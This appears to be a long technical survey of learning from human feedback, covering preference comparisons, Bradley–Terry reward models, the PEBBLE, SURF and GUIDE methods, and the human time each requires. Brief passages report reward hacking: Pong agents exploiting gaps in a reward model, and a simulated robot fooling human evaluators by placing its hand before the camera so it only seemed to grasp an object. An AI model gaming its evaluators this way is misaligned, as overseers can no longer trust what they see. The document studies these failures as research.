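Deep TAMER and Deep COACH agents learned only while a person watched, which limited how long they could practise. Christiano, Leike and colleagues removed this limit in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In their method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a neural network learns from their answers to score behaviour as they would. The agent then practises for millions of steps using the network's scores, mostly with nobody watching.

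These agents learned to play Atari games from the screen and to control simulated robots. They started from random policies, with no behavioural prior and no pretrained encoder. These results are evidence against the claim that learning from people requires a pretrained generative model.

### How a comparison becomes a reward

The trainer sees two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The program discards the pairs that the trainer can't judge. The *reward model* gives every step in a clip a number, and adding these up gives totals R₁ and R₂ for the two clips. The probability that the trainer prefers the first clip is then

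P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two totals are equal, each option has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 raises the chance for the option with the higher total to 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual answers as probable as possible.

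Suppose the reward model for the corridor has one number for a step right and one for a step left, both starting at 0. In the first clip the agent goes right twice, from A to C. In the second it goes right and then back left. Both clips total 0, so the predicted probability that the trainer prefers the first is 50 per cent. The trainer chooses the first clip, so the prediction was 0.5 too low. With a step size of 1, each number rises by 0.5 for every extra time its step occurs in the preferred clip, and falls by 0.5 for every extra time it occurs in the other. The first clip has one more step right and one fewer step left than the second, so the reward for a step right rises to 0.5 and the reward for a step left falls to −0.5. The first clip now totals 1 and the second 0, and the predicted probability rises to 73 per cent.

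The step to the right that both clips share cancels out, so the update depends only on what differs between them. The trainer also doesn't have to react at the right moment, because each answer compares two complete clips. TAMER and COACH both needed an estimate of how long ago the behaviour the trainer was responding to had occurred.

Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length. Comparisons therefore carry no information about whether the agent is doing well overall, and a generous trainer can't inflate the rewards. Such generosity trapped Knox and Stone's far-sighted agents in praise loops. Christiano and colleagues' agents were also far-sighted, with discount factors of 0.99 for Atari games and 0.995 for robots.

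They also hid the ends of episodes from the Atari agents, and in the robot tasks they replaced early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. They did this because an episode that ends when the robot falls over reveals part of the task. The change also protects against praise loops, as it did in Knox and Stone's maze.

People sometimes press the wrong key. If two clips' total rewards differ by 10, the formula gives the less likely answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake would change the rewards about as much as any answer can. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a tenth of all answers are random. The predicted probability of either answer then never falls below 5 per cent, and a mistake has little effect when the clips' totals are very different.

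### Judging what happens in the clip

Trainers' instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen", consider only events they could see, and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. TAMER relies on the trainer to foresee where an action will lead, whereas here the reinforcement learner accounts for later consequences by maximising the sum of predicted rewards over time. The trainer therefore need not be good at planning, provided they can recognise a good event when it occurs.

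Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm gave most of the feedback. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. For the simulated robots, they received explicitly ranked criteria. They judged clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot, first by its movement to the right, and then by its height if the clips were roughly equal. These instructions are nearly a reward function in words, so the robot experiments mainly test whether people can pass on a goal that someone has already defined.

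### Practice without the trainer

Three processes run at the same time, each at its own speed:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm changes its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model learns from all or the most recent of the answers.

Each Atari agent practised for 50 million steps. At the clips' speed of 15 steps a second, that is more than 900 hours of play, which would take a trainer over five months of full-time work to watch. The 5,500 comparisons for each game covered at most 275,000 steps, or about half a per cent of the total. For the rest, the agent learned from the reward model's predictions.

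TAMER's feedback model can also be used after the trainer leaves, but an agent that considers only immediate feedback gains little from further practice. Knox and Stone first tried far-sighted learning with feedback models that were no longer updated. Christiano and colleagues instead kept asking for new feedback while the agent practised, so people could correct the reward model as the behaviour changed.

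The choice of clips matters because human answers are scarce. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their normalised outputs. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those for which the three models' predictions differed most. A pair is worth asking about if the predicted probabilities that a person will prefer the first clip are 10, 50 and 90 per cent, but the answer will probably add little if all three are 80 per cent. The spread of predictions was only a rough guide to which pairs to ask about, and in some tasks random pairs worked better.

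Trainers also made more comparisons early on. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from the random starting policy. For each Atari game, trainers made 500 comparisons of random play before the agent started to learn, and the rate fell as it practised. Random clips were still useful because one of two poor attempts is often slightly better than the other. A trainer can prefer a robot that falls forwards to one that falls backwards, even if neither can walk yet.

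### What the agents learned from people

Christiano and colleagues tested eight simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged robot walk. They trained agents on comparisons from humans, on comparisons from a simulated trainer that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward itself. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though their progress was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success.

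Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. But on the four-legged robot, human answers worked significantly better. People had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided the agent better than the hand-written bonus for staying upright in the true reward.

The seven Atari games were harder. With a simulated trainer, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong after only 3,300 comparisons. In Seaquest and Qbert they approached that level more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a great deal but never reached it.

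Human trainers gave 5,500 answers per game. On most games, agents trained on these answers performed similarly to or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, and often about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of their work as possible causes. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

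In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback beat a standard learner that used the game's score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores. Feedback from the simulated trainer had the same problem because it was based on the score. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, which allowed the agent to improve before it had passed any cars.

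Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Each result from human feedback comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs. One of the authors gave the feedback for two of the eight robot tasks. Differences of a few per cent between human and simulated trainers therefore mean little, but the large improvements over random behaviour are clear.

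The researchers trained three further behaviours for which no reward function existed. Hopper learned to perform repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg, and an agent in Enduro learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, with a less elegant result. People could therefore specify a new behaviour faster than an expert could write a reward function for it.

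### When feedback stops too early

Agents did much worse when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. In Pong, these agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Their reward models had captured only part of the task. As the policy improved, it reached situations unlike those in the early clips. The reward model's predictions were unreliable in these situations, and there were no new comparisons to correct them.

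The rallies resemble the praise loops that Knox and Stone's agents fell into by exploiting real generosity in people's feedback, but the Pong agents exploited gaps in what the reward model had learned. Later comparisons can close such gaps, because a trainer shown a clip of pointless rallying beside one in which the agent scores can prefer the second.

Continued feedback doesn't help if the trainer can't see the mistake. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

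Christiano and colleagues also tested clip length and the form of the answer. In the robot tasks, single frames worked much worse than clips, and an agent would have needed far more comparisons to do as well. Longer clips helped more per answer but less per frame. People need a moment to understand any scene, so very short clips waste their time. The robots learned much less well when the simulated trainer gave the exact total reward for each clip instead of a comparison, probably because the totals varied so widely in size. In Atari, where the program reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither form of answer was consistently better.

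### The price in agent steps

The method needed few human comparisons but a great deal of practice. Warnell and colleagues objected that it requires a simulator running in the background and on the order of 10 million steps during the interaction, which only very powerful hardware can provide. Deep TAMER learned in real time and could run on an ordinary laptop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, which introduced Deep COACH, similarly objected that, although hundreds or thousands of human answers are enough, the agent needs millions of steps to reach a satisfactory policy in some tasks.

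Christiano and colleagues argued that an agent's time usually costs far less than a person's. An Atari run took about a day on a rented machine and cost roughly $25, while five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. Free labels would have reduced the combined cost by only about 60 per cent.

This reply holds for video games and simulated robots but not for every task. The backflip agent gathered about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that ran much faster than real time. A physical robot would have to practise continuously for almost three days to gather the same experience, and would land badly many times. Deep COACH needs fewer steps, which is a real advantage for a robot without an accurate simulator.

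Later research has reduced the dependence on an existing simulator. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people judge clips from a simulator that the program has learned. After 20 minutes of human feedback, agents trained on comparisons did considerably better than agents trained with another method that used quicker but sparser labels.

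### Cutting the number of comparisons

Random behaviour gives a trainer little to compare, because the clips look alike and show nothing coherent. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) therefore had the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone gave feedback, rewarding it for reaching states far from those it had already visited. The trainer then saw more varied behaviour from the first comparison.

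PEBBLE also reused old experience, which the 2017 agents could not do safely. Each stored step includes the reward the model predicted at the time, which goes out of date when the model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step after each update. On a four-legged walking task, this relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further.

With 1,400 simulated comparisons, PEBBLE matched a learner trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. A version of the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm did not match that same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also learned six robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, but these needed between 2,500 and 50,000 comparisons. A person who spent three to five seconds on each comparison would need 42 to 69 hours to answer 50,000.

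Exploration gives the agent a better starting point than random movement, so PEBBLE is a borderline case of learning from scratch. The agent has no behavioural prior, and its early exploration aims for variety rather than anything people would want. Still, the benefit of exploration supports the idea that feedback is more useful when the agent already does a range of things for people to judge. A behavioural prior could also provide that range, but the PEBBLE experiments show that exploration can provide it without one.

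*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) obtained more training data from each human answer. When the reward model gave a probability of at least 99 per cent that a trainer would prefer one of two clips, the program treated that prediction as an answer and learned from it too. It also cut slightly shorter clips from those the trainer had compared, assuming that the preference would stay the same. SURF solved a window-opening task with 400 comparisons, while PEBBLE used 2,500. With 200 comparisons, it learned to walk from images about as well as a learner given the true reward.

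The main results show how far the numbers fell, and who supplied the answers.

| Method | Task | Comparisons | Trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Each simulated robot task | 700 | People |
| Christiano and colleagues | Each Atari game | 5,500 | People |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflip | 900 | An author |
| PEBBLE | Backflip | 50 | An author |
| PEBBLE | Walking and running | 400–1,400 | A program |
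| PEBBLE | Robot-arm tasks | 2,500–50,000 | A program |
| SURF | Window opening | 400 | A program |
| SURF | Walking and running | 100 or 1,000 | A program |

The number of comparisons used to train the backflip fell from 900 to 50, a large drop, but nobody scored the two results on a common scale, and the trainers in both cases knew how the method worked.

More recent methods continue to improve how questions are chosen and how the agent explores. *SENIOR* (2025) adds both improvements to PEBBLE and includes four tasks on a physical robot. Other methods need fewer comparisons because they start with more knowledge. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) builds prior knowledge into the reward, in one version by extracting a reward from 50 demonstrations. *UBP2* (2026) learns with no earlier interactions, no pretrained reward model and no pretrained model of the environment. It describes itself as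 the first method to do so among those that learn to predict how the environment will respond, which suggests that using some form of prior data has become common.

### Programs in place of people

Most of the evidence for these savings comes from simulated trainers, which are programs that answer instantly. The true reward is known, so researchers can measure success exactly. PEBBLE's benchmark results average ten runs, so a single robot-arm task with 50,000 comparisons per run would take people at least 400 hours to answer. The only people who trained PEBBLE agents were its authors, who gave 50 to 200 answers per behaviour. They taught a four-legged robot to wave a leg and a two-legged one to walk on both legs, after the benchmark's own reward function had led it to use only one.

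A simulated trainer that always prefers the clip with the higher reward makes no mistakes from fatigue, confusion or carelessness. This particularly suits SURF, which learns from its own predictions only when they are almost certain. Under the 2017 assumption that a tenth of a person's answers are random, a model could predict which clip the person will choose with at most 95 per cent confidence.

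In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) therefore built simulated trainers with human weaknesses. One gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and another chose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Others skipped pairs in which neither clip was good, declared ties between similar clips, or gave more weight to the end of a clip. PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method did fairly well with trainers who were always right, including those who skipped pairs or declared ties. On the harder four-legged task, skips and ties even helped. But both methods often did poorly when the trainer could give wrong answers.

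The methods had trouble even with the trainer that followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which their reward models assume. Assuming the right kind of noise is evidently not enough when each answer has so much influence. B-Pref's description of the reward model leaves out the 2017 allowance for random answers, which may have made the methods more fragile. However, Lee and colleagues found no benefit from label smoothing, a similar correction that makes training less confident in each answer.

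Human feedback has sometimes produced better results than simulated feedback, as in Enduro and on the four-legged robot in 2017, although *SENIOR* describes its simulated trainer as setting an upper limit on performance. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the methods compared did much worse with simulated answers than with human ones, and the paper concludes that the two should not be treated as interchangeable. Simulated trainers can therefore make a method rank higher or lower than it would with human feedback.

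Studies that use other people as trainers tend to be small or use simple tasks. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) held sessions of 1 to 1.5 hours in which participants compared clips of a swinging pendulum. The researchers found this task very easy and added one in which a cart has to swing a pole upright.

Several other studies used *offline* learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour instead of practising. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people taught an agent to find a goal in a maze, and the best method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with simulated answers and 75.5 with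 human ones. Most scores hardly changed, but the score on one walking dataset fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

These results suggest that reward models can work with human answers, but are weaker evidence about learning from scratch. A recording may already contain the behaviour people want, in which case the learner only has to identify it. The 2017 agents had to produce that behaviour before people could choose it in a comparison.

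Disagreement between people is also a problem, because the Bradley–Terry model in these methods assumes one reward function behind all the answers. If half the trainers prefer a fast walk and half a steady one, no single reward function can predict both groups' answers well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several ways of choosing informative questions, mostly with simulated answers from one consistent trainer. On answers from a crowd of real people, none of the reward models predicted preferences well, and no method of choosing questions did better than random choice. The paper suggests that the crowd's preferences may have followed several patterns.

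People's standards can also change during a session. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts people's real-time numerical feedback into comparisons between nearby moments. A trainer who has become stricter over ten minutes will still usually give the better of two neighbouring moments the higher score. The method then combines reward models trained on different people's feedback to reduce the influence of any one trainer's habits.

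Researchers still use simulated trainers, even to study such differences. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) represents its users with programs that weigh aspects of a robot's behaviour differently, and adds mistakes to their answers using a scheme from B-Pref.

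## How much feedback it took and what it asked of trainers

Researchers often call a method "sample-efficient" without saying which samples they mean. Learning from people uses at least three things: the trainer's signals, the agent's steps and human hours. Using more of one doesn't necessarily mean using proportionally more of the others. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as an earlier method by Riad Akrour and colleagues, yet used less than ten times as much human time, because their trainers compared clips of a second or two instead of whole runs. A method can also reduce human time by using more agent steps, as theirs did.

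### Signals, steps and hours

The table gives all three quantities for the main experiments and some conditions that made each task easier or harder. Human time is per agent and excludes practice. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from rates or graphs where the paper gives no direct count.

| Method and task | Signals | Agent steps | Human time | Actions | Input | Trainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
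| TAMER, Tetris | Not reported | Under 900* | About 15 min | Varies with the piece | 22 hand-built features | 9 people |
| TAMER, Mountain Car | Not reported | Under 4,000 on average* | Under 10 min on average* | 3 | Features of two numbers | 19 people |
| COACH, wheeled robot | Not reported | Under 3,700 per behaviour* | Under 2 min per behaviour | 5 | Hand-built image features | 1 co-author |
| Deep TAMER, Bowling | About 1,000 | About 18,000* | 15 min | 4 | Images, pretrained encoder | 9 people |
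| Deep COACH, Minecraft | Under 100 | Hundreds | 10–15 min | 3 | Images, pretrained encoder | 2 co-authors |
| Comparisons, simulated robots | 700 | Millions in some tasks | 35–58 min* | Continuous | Measurements from the simulator | Contractors, and an author for 2 of 8 tasks |
| Comparisons, Atari | 5,500 | 50 million | About 5 h | Up to 18 | Images, no pretrained encoder | Contractors |

The methods rank differently by human time, feedback signals and agent steps. COACH used the least human time, Deep COACH the fewest reported signals, and comparisons by far the most agent steps. The Atari agents trained on comparisons took about 9,000 steps per answer, while Deep TAMER's agents took about 18 per key press. Neither Knox and Stone nor MacGlashan and colleagues reported how many signals their trainers gave, so the papers don't show whether Deep COACH needed fewer than COACH.

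The rows also differ in task and trainer, so they can't be used to rank the algorithms. The shortest training time and the fewest signals both come from researchers who trained their own algorithm on a task with five or fewer actions.

Some of the published figures are approximate. Warnell and colleagues write that Deep TAMER needs "just a few thousand time steps", but the agents had taken about 8,400 by the time they outscored their trainers. The count of 1,000 signals is an order-of-magnitude estimate, since one signal every 25 steps would come to 720. For Atari, 5,500 answers at three to five seconds each would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. Christiano and colleagues say their longest experiment took five hours, so those trainers must have worked near the faster end of the range.

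Training can also take much longer than the hours people spend giving feedback. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each. At a rate of 750 answers an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours of work. But the contractors answered a new batch only about every six hours, and the agent took another 1.2 million steps in each interval. At that pace, a run of 50 million steps lasts more than ten days. A trainer using COACH sees a result within two minutes, which matters to someone who wants to change a robot's behaviour right away.

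### How much an answer can carry

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one *bit*, the information in the toss of a fair coin. It carries less if the questioner can partly predict it. If the probability of "yes" is p, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A choice between two clips gives 1 bit of information on average when both are equally likely to be picked, about 0.47 bits when one has a 90% chance of being picked, and only 0.08 bits when that chance is 99%. The 700 comparisons in the robot experiments therefore gave at most 700 bits if every answer was a plain choice between two clips. At four seconds each, they took about 47 minutes.

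Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield "a few hundred bits per hour per human", which fits their other figures. Each answer carries at most one bit, so their 750 answers an hour could provide at most 750 bits. People gave the wrong answer between 5 and 10 per cent of the time, and random errors at those rates reduce the maximum to between 0.71 and 0.53 bits per answer, or roughly 400 to 535 bits an hour. A demonstration can carry far more, since a player who picks one of 18 joystick actions 15 times a second could in principle convey about 60 bits a second, though the actual figure is lower because much of what a good player does is predictable.

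Trainers could choose either clip, declare a tie or answer "can't tell", so each response could carry up to two bits. Ties often convey little, because in games where points are rare, such as Private Eye, most pairs contain no reward in either clip and a tie is the expected answer. Comparisons also don't directly show how much better one clip is than the other. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 and to one worth 100, and the trainer gives the same answer in both cases. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include other pairs that link the two amounts. In the submarine game Seaquest, the comparisons failed to convey how much more it was worth to bring all the divers to the surface than to shoot enemies.

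In live feedback, the timing of a key press can also carry information. If a trainer has a 2 per cent chance of pressing "p" at each step and the same chance of pressing "n", which matches Deep TAMER's average of one press every 25 steps, each step carries up to 0.28 bits. That is up to seven bits for each press and the silence around it. Deep TAMER uses only a fraction of this information, because it ignores silence and spreads each press over about 76 steps. Much of the timing also reflects how quickly the trainer happened to react.

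The bound of 700 bits does not rule out training a neural network with many thousands of weights, because it limits only what the trainer can tell the agent about the goal. The agent can learn how to reach that goal from its own experience. Seven hundred bits are enough to pick out one goal from 2⁷⁰⁰, a number with 211 digits. If a corridor has a possible goal at each end, the trainer needs only one bit to tell the agent which way to go, even if the agent needs many steps of practice to learn to walk there. The Atari agents likewise learned from answers that covered less than 1 per cent of their steps.

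The bound matters when a task consists of many unrelated decisions. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 situations, each with four possible actions, and knowing the right action in one does not help predict the right action in another. Specifying all 1,000 right actions takes 2,000 bits. At 750 bits an hour, a trainer making comparisons would need at least two hours and forty minutes, even if every answer was correct and every question perfectly chosen. Most real tasks have more structure than this, and a learner that starts with good assumptions about that structure needs fewer bits from the trainer.

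### Attention, timing and skill

Hours measure only part of the burden on a trainer. Trainers who compare clips can pause between answers, but those who give live feedback have to keep watching. Deep TAMER's trainers gave live feedback by pressing a key about every 1.25 seconds for 15 minutes.

Trainers also have to give feedback in time, and their reaction times depend on what is on the screen. Knox and Stone drew on a 1984 study by William Hockley for TAMER's delay model. In that study, even the fastest responses in a visual search slowed as the number of items grew. A delay model that suits a simple screen may therefore be wrong for a crowded one. The Deep COACH trainers avoided the problem by slowing Minecraft down.

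Live feedback also requires one person to watch one agent as it runs. Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent on 16 copies of the game at once, so a live trainer would have had to watch 16 screens. Their contractors instead signed up for slots on a spreadsheet, and could start ten minutes early or late for the robot tasks and half an hour early or late for Atari. The server still sometimes ran out of clips and left contractors waiting, and the Hopper agent progressed irregularly because one contractor departed from the usual schedule.

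Comparisons require more skill than one might expect. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them to judge only the outcomes they could see. Random mistakes at the rate they made them did little harm in most games, but did a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where exploration is difficult. Some of their deliberate judgements also caused problems. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes do better by missing the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

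These trainers had a sensible idea of good play and applied it to clips 1.7 seconds long. The problem was how the agent could use the resulting rewards over a whole game. Ibarz and colleagues also found that trainers favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The trainers meant to encourage exploration, but their preferences trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. A person who judges clips well may still design rewards poorly, and anyone who compares clips for training is to some extent designing rewards.

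People also use signals for purposes the algorithm does not allow for. In Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated kitchen where people taught an agent with rewards, some used a reward to encourage an action the agent had not yet taken. Suppose the agent in the corridor has just stepped left from C to B, and the trainer presses "p" to urge it back to the right. Both TAMER and COACH would process the press as approval of the step left. A separate key for suggestions would make the meaning clearer, but it would give the trainer one more thing to manage. The trainers in Sophie's Kitchen also changed their approach as they formed a view of how the agent learned.

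Feedback can be much scarcer outside the laboratory. Isbell and Shelton (2001) report that Cobot received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users over five months in LambdaMOO, an online text world. That is about 12 per user, or 21 a day. A Deep TAMER trainer would give 3,171 signals in under 50 minutes. Cobot still learned non-trivial preferences for a number of its users, but they wanted different things from it, so their feedback did not all support the same behaviour.

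MacGlashan and colleagues note that the Cobot project had difficulty with feedback that diminished over time. Researchers have since studied trainer engagement directly. Warnell and colleagues cite a series of TAMER studies by Li and others, published between 2013 and 2017, on how engagement relates to feedback quality. In one, the researchers tried to raise engagement by making the agent's behaviour more informative to the trainer.

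### Fifty people with a rating scale

For *GUIDE*, Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks, and paid them $20 per session. The participants were told only to assess how well the agent was doing. Each person gave feedback on the three games from *CREW*, spending five minutes on Bowling and ten minutes each on the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek.

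Evaluators gave a continuous rating between −1 and 1 while the agent acted, instead of pressing a key for good or bad. The program recorded about two ratings a second, or about 1,200 in ten minutes. Because these are readings of a moving scale, they represent much less deliberate judgement than 1,200 key presses would.

The program added the ratings to a task reward that arrived only at the end of an episode, so the agents never depended on people alone, unlike those in the table. It stored each rating with the three images and the actions it applied to, and trained a network to predict the ratings. When the evaluator left, the network's predictions replaced the ratings. In the original study, the agents trained this way for another ten minutes, and the researchers tested them every minute or two under conditions new to the agents.

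The method's success depended heavily on the evaluator. The 15 people with the highest scores on a set of cognitive tests trained better agents than the group as a whole. This is a practical problem for a method intended for ordinary users, who will not usually take such tests before teaching a robot.

*Pref-GUIDE* used the same recordings to look for inconsistency within each person's ratings. A pretrained image network turned each short stretch of play into a list of numbers, and a second program placed similar stretches close together on a map. Neighbouring points should have had similar ratings if people had applied a constant standard, but in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek they mostly did not. Pairs of nearly identical scenes, at least 100 steps apart, could receive very different ratings. The inconsistency was weaker in Bowling, which is shorter and looks much the same throughout.

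This evidence is visual and doesn't measure how large the inconsistency was. The image network might also have missed differences that mattered to the evaluators. But the explanation in *Pref-GUIDE* is plausible: people reward an agent for exploring at first, and later expect it to head for the goal. It also fits the virtual-dog experiment, in which the same step earned praise or criticism depending on the dog's earlier behaviour.

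A model that fits the ratings directly can rank behaviours wrongly when the evaluator becomes stricter over time. For example, an evaluator might rate searching at 0.6 and standing still at 0.1 early in the session, then rate them at −0.2 and −0.8 later. If the agent mostly stands still at first and mostly searches later, the model might receive nine early ratings and one late one for standing still, and the reverse for searching. The average would be 0.01 for standing still and −0.12 for searching, so the model would rank standing still higher even though the evaluator preferred searching throughout.

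*Pref-GUIDE* avoids this by comparing only ratings within the same five-second window. Each window holds ten ratings, which form 45 pairs. In each pair, the program treats the stretch of behaviour with the higher rating as the preferred one, or declares a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range. A reward model then learns from these pairs as it would from ordinary comparisons. The 45 pairs hold at most about 22 bits of information, rather than 45, because they all follow from one ranking of ten items. The method gets more use out of each rating without requiring new input from the evaluator.

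Its weakness is that it never directly compares moments that are far apart. If the agent wandered only in the first minute and chased treasure only in the ninth, no window would contain both behaviours, and the model would have to infer from other pairs which was better.

A voting version also accounts for differences between people by first training a separate reward model for each of the 50 evaluators. Each model then votes on the same pairs, and the average vote becomes the label for a final reward model. If the models are split, the label stays close to a tie, so the final model learns less from pairs on which people disagree.

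After the live phase, the agents trained without a person for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other two games. With the 15 high-scoring evaluators, local comparisons beat direct prediction of the ratings in all three games, but with all 50 they did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Voting gave the best results for both groups, and in the two harder games it beat a reward that experts had designed from distances and the area explored. Removing either the short windows or the allowance for ties made the agents worse.

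Training a single reward model on everyone's data worked better than voting in Bowling but worse in the other games, where trainers had more often given conflicting labels to similar behaviour. A plain majority vote, which ignores how close the vote was, also did worse than averaging.

*Pref-GUIDE* says voting filtered out noise from weaker evaluators, but it more likely averaged out errors spread across the whole group. By the paper's own count, the 15 people with the lowest cognitive scores supplied between 29 and 30 per cent of the winning votes, almost exactly their share of the group. Their models matched the majority about as often as anyone else's, so voting did not work by overruling them in particular.

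The improvement also took more feedback in total than the phrase "ten minutes of feedback" suggests. A final reward model for the treasure hunt used ten minutes of feedback from each of 50 people. That adds up to more than eight hours, close to the nine hours that Ibarz and colleagues needed for 6,800 comparisons.

### If every situation needed its own thousand signals

A few minutes or hours of human time is a modest amount for one behaviour, but the total could become prohibitive if an agent had to learn many behaviours and each needed its own feedback. If each new task, or each new situation within a task, required 1,000 signals, a person would need 15 minutes to give them at Deep TAMER's rate, or about 67 minutes to make 1,000 comparisons at four seconds each.

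| Tasks or situations | Time with live key presses | Time with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 100 | 25 hours | 111 hours |
| 10,000 | 2,500 hours | 11,100 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 hours | 1.1 million hours |

Working about 2,000 hours a year, one full-time person would need 15 months to cover ten thousand situations with key presses, or five and a half years with comparisons. A million situations would take 125 years with key presses or more than 550 with comparisons.

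Learning a whole task realistically takes about 1,000 feedback signals. Christiano and colleagues' agents needed between 800 and 1,300 comparisons for each new behaviour, even when the researchers had already used the same robot or game. In Enduro, for example, the agent that learned to stay level with other cars reused neither the behaviour nor the reward model of the agent that had learned to overtake.

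Within a task, a learner can apply feedback on one situation to others, so assuming that each situation needs its own feedback is much too pessimistic. A Tetris trainer's feedback on one hole affects how the learner rates every board with holes, and a reward model scores millions of moments that no person has judged. The amount of feedback needed depends on how many situations differ so much that feedback on one is useless for the others. None of these experiments measured that number, which varies with the learner as well as the environment.

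### Pooling trainers and choosing questions

Sharing the work among many people shortens the wait but does not reduce the total. If 50 people split 2,500 hours, each still has to give 50 hours. The total falls only if each person's feedback also helps in situations that someone else would otherwise have had to judge. Some people are also less reliable than others, and voting in *Pref-GUIDE* gives them all the same weight.

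A program can instead estimate how far to trust each trainer. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends policy shaping, which treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about the best action. Policy shaping originally required the trainer's accuracy to be set in advance, but the extended version estimates it for each trainer while learning which actions are best.

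How much a piece of feedback counts depends on how reliable the trainer is. A "right" from a trainer who is correct 90 per cent of the time multiplies the odds that an action is good by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A "wrong" from a trainer who is correct 60 per cent of the time divides them by only 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If one trainer of the first kind approves of an action and two of the second kind disapprove, the odds are multiplied by 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4. Starting from even odds, the action is then 80 per cent likely to be good, even though most of the trainers disapproved. A trainer who is correct only 20 per cent of the time is also useful, because the program can learn to reverse their feedback.

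The program has no correct answers to check trainers against, so it estimates their reliability largely from how well they agree with one another and with what the agent has learned from the task's own reward. This works when trainers want the same thing and some make more mistakes than others. If they want different things, it may treat a minority's preferences as errors. The method would have suited Cobot's 254 users poorly because their preferences differed.

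Erskine and colleagues also reduce the number of questions. After each episode, the program ranks the agent's actions by how uncertain it is whether each was the best available, and asks the trainers only about the most uncertain ones. Agents learned faster this way in most of the tasks they tried, including small games such as Taxi and Pac-Man. In a simulation of blood-glucose control for people with type 1 diabetes, the method outperformed the alternatives. However, all the trainers were programs, and all the agents also received the task reward. The results therefore don't show whether people can answer the uncertain questions as reliably as the easy ones. The program may be uncertain because the two options really are hard to tell apart.

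Choosing which comparisons to ask trainers for has had mixed success. Ibarz and colleagues tried the 2017 method of selecting clips on which several reward models disagree, but dropped it because it did no better than random choice and slowed training.

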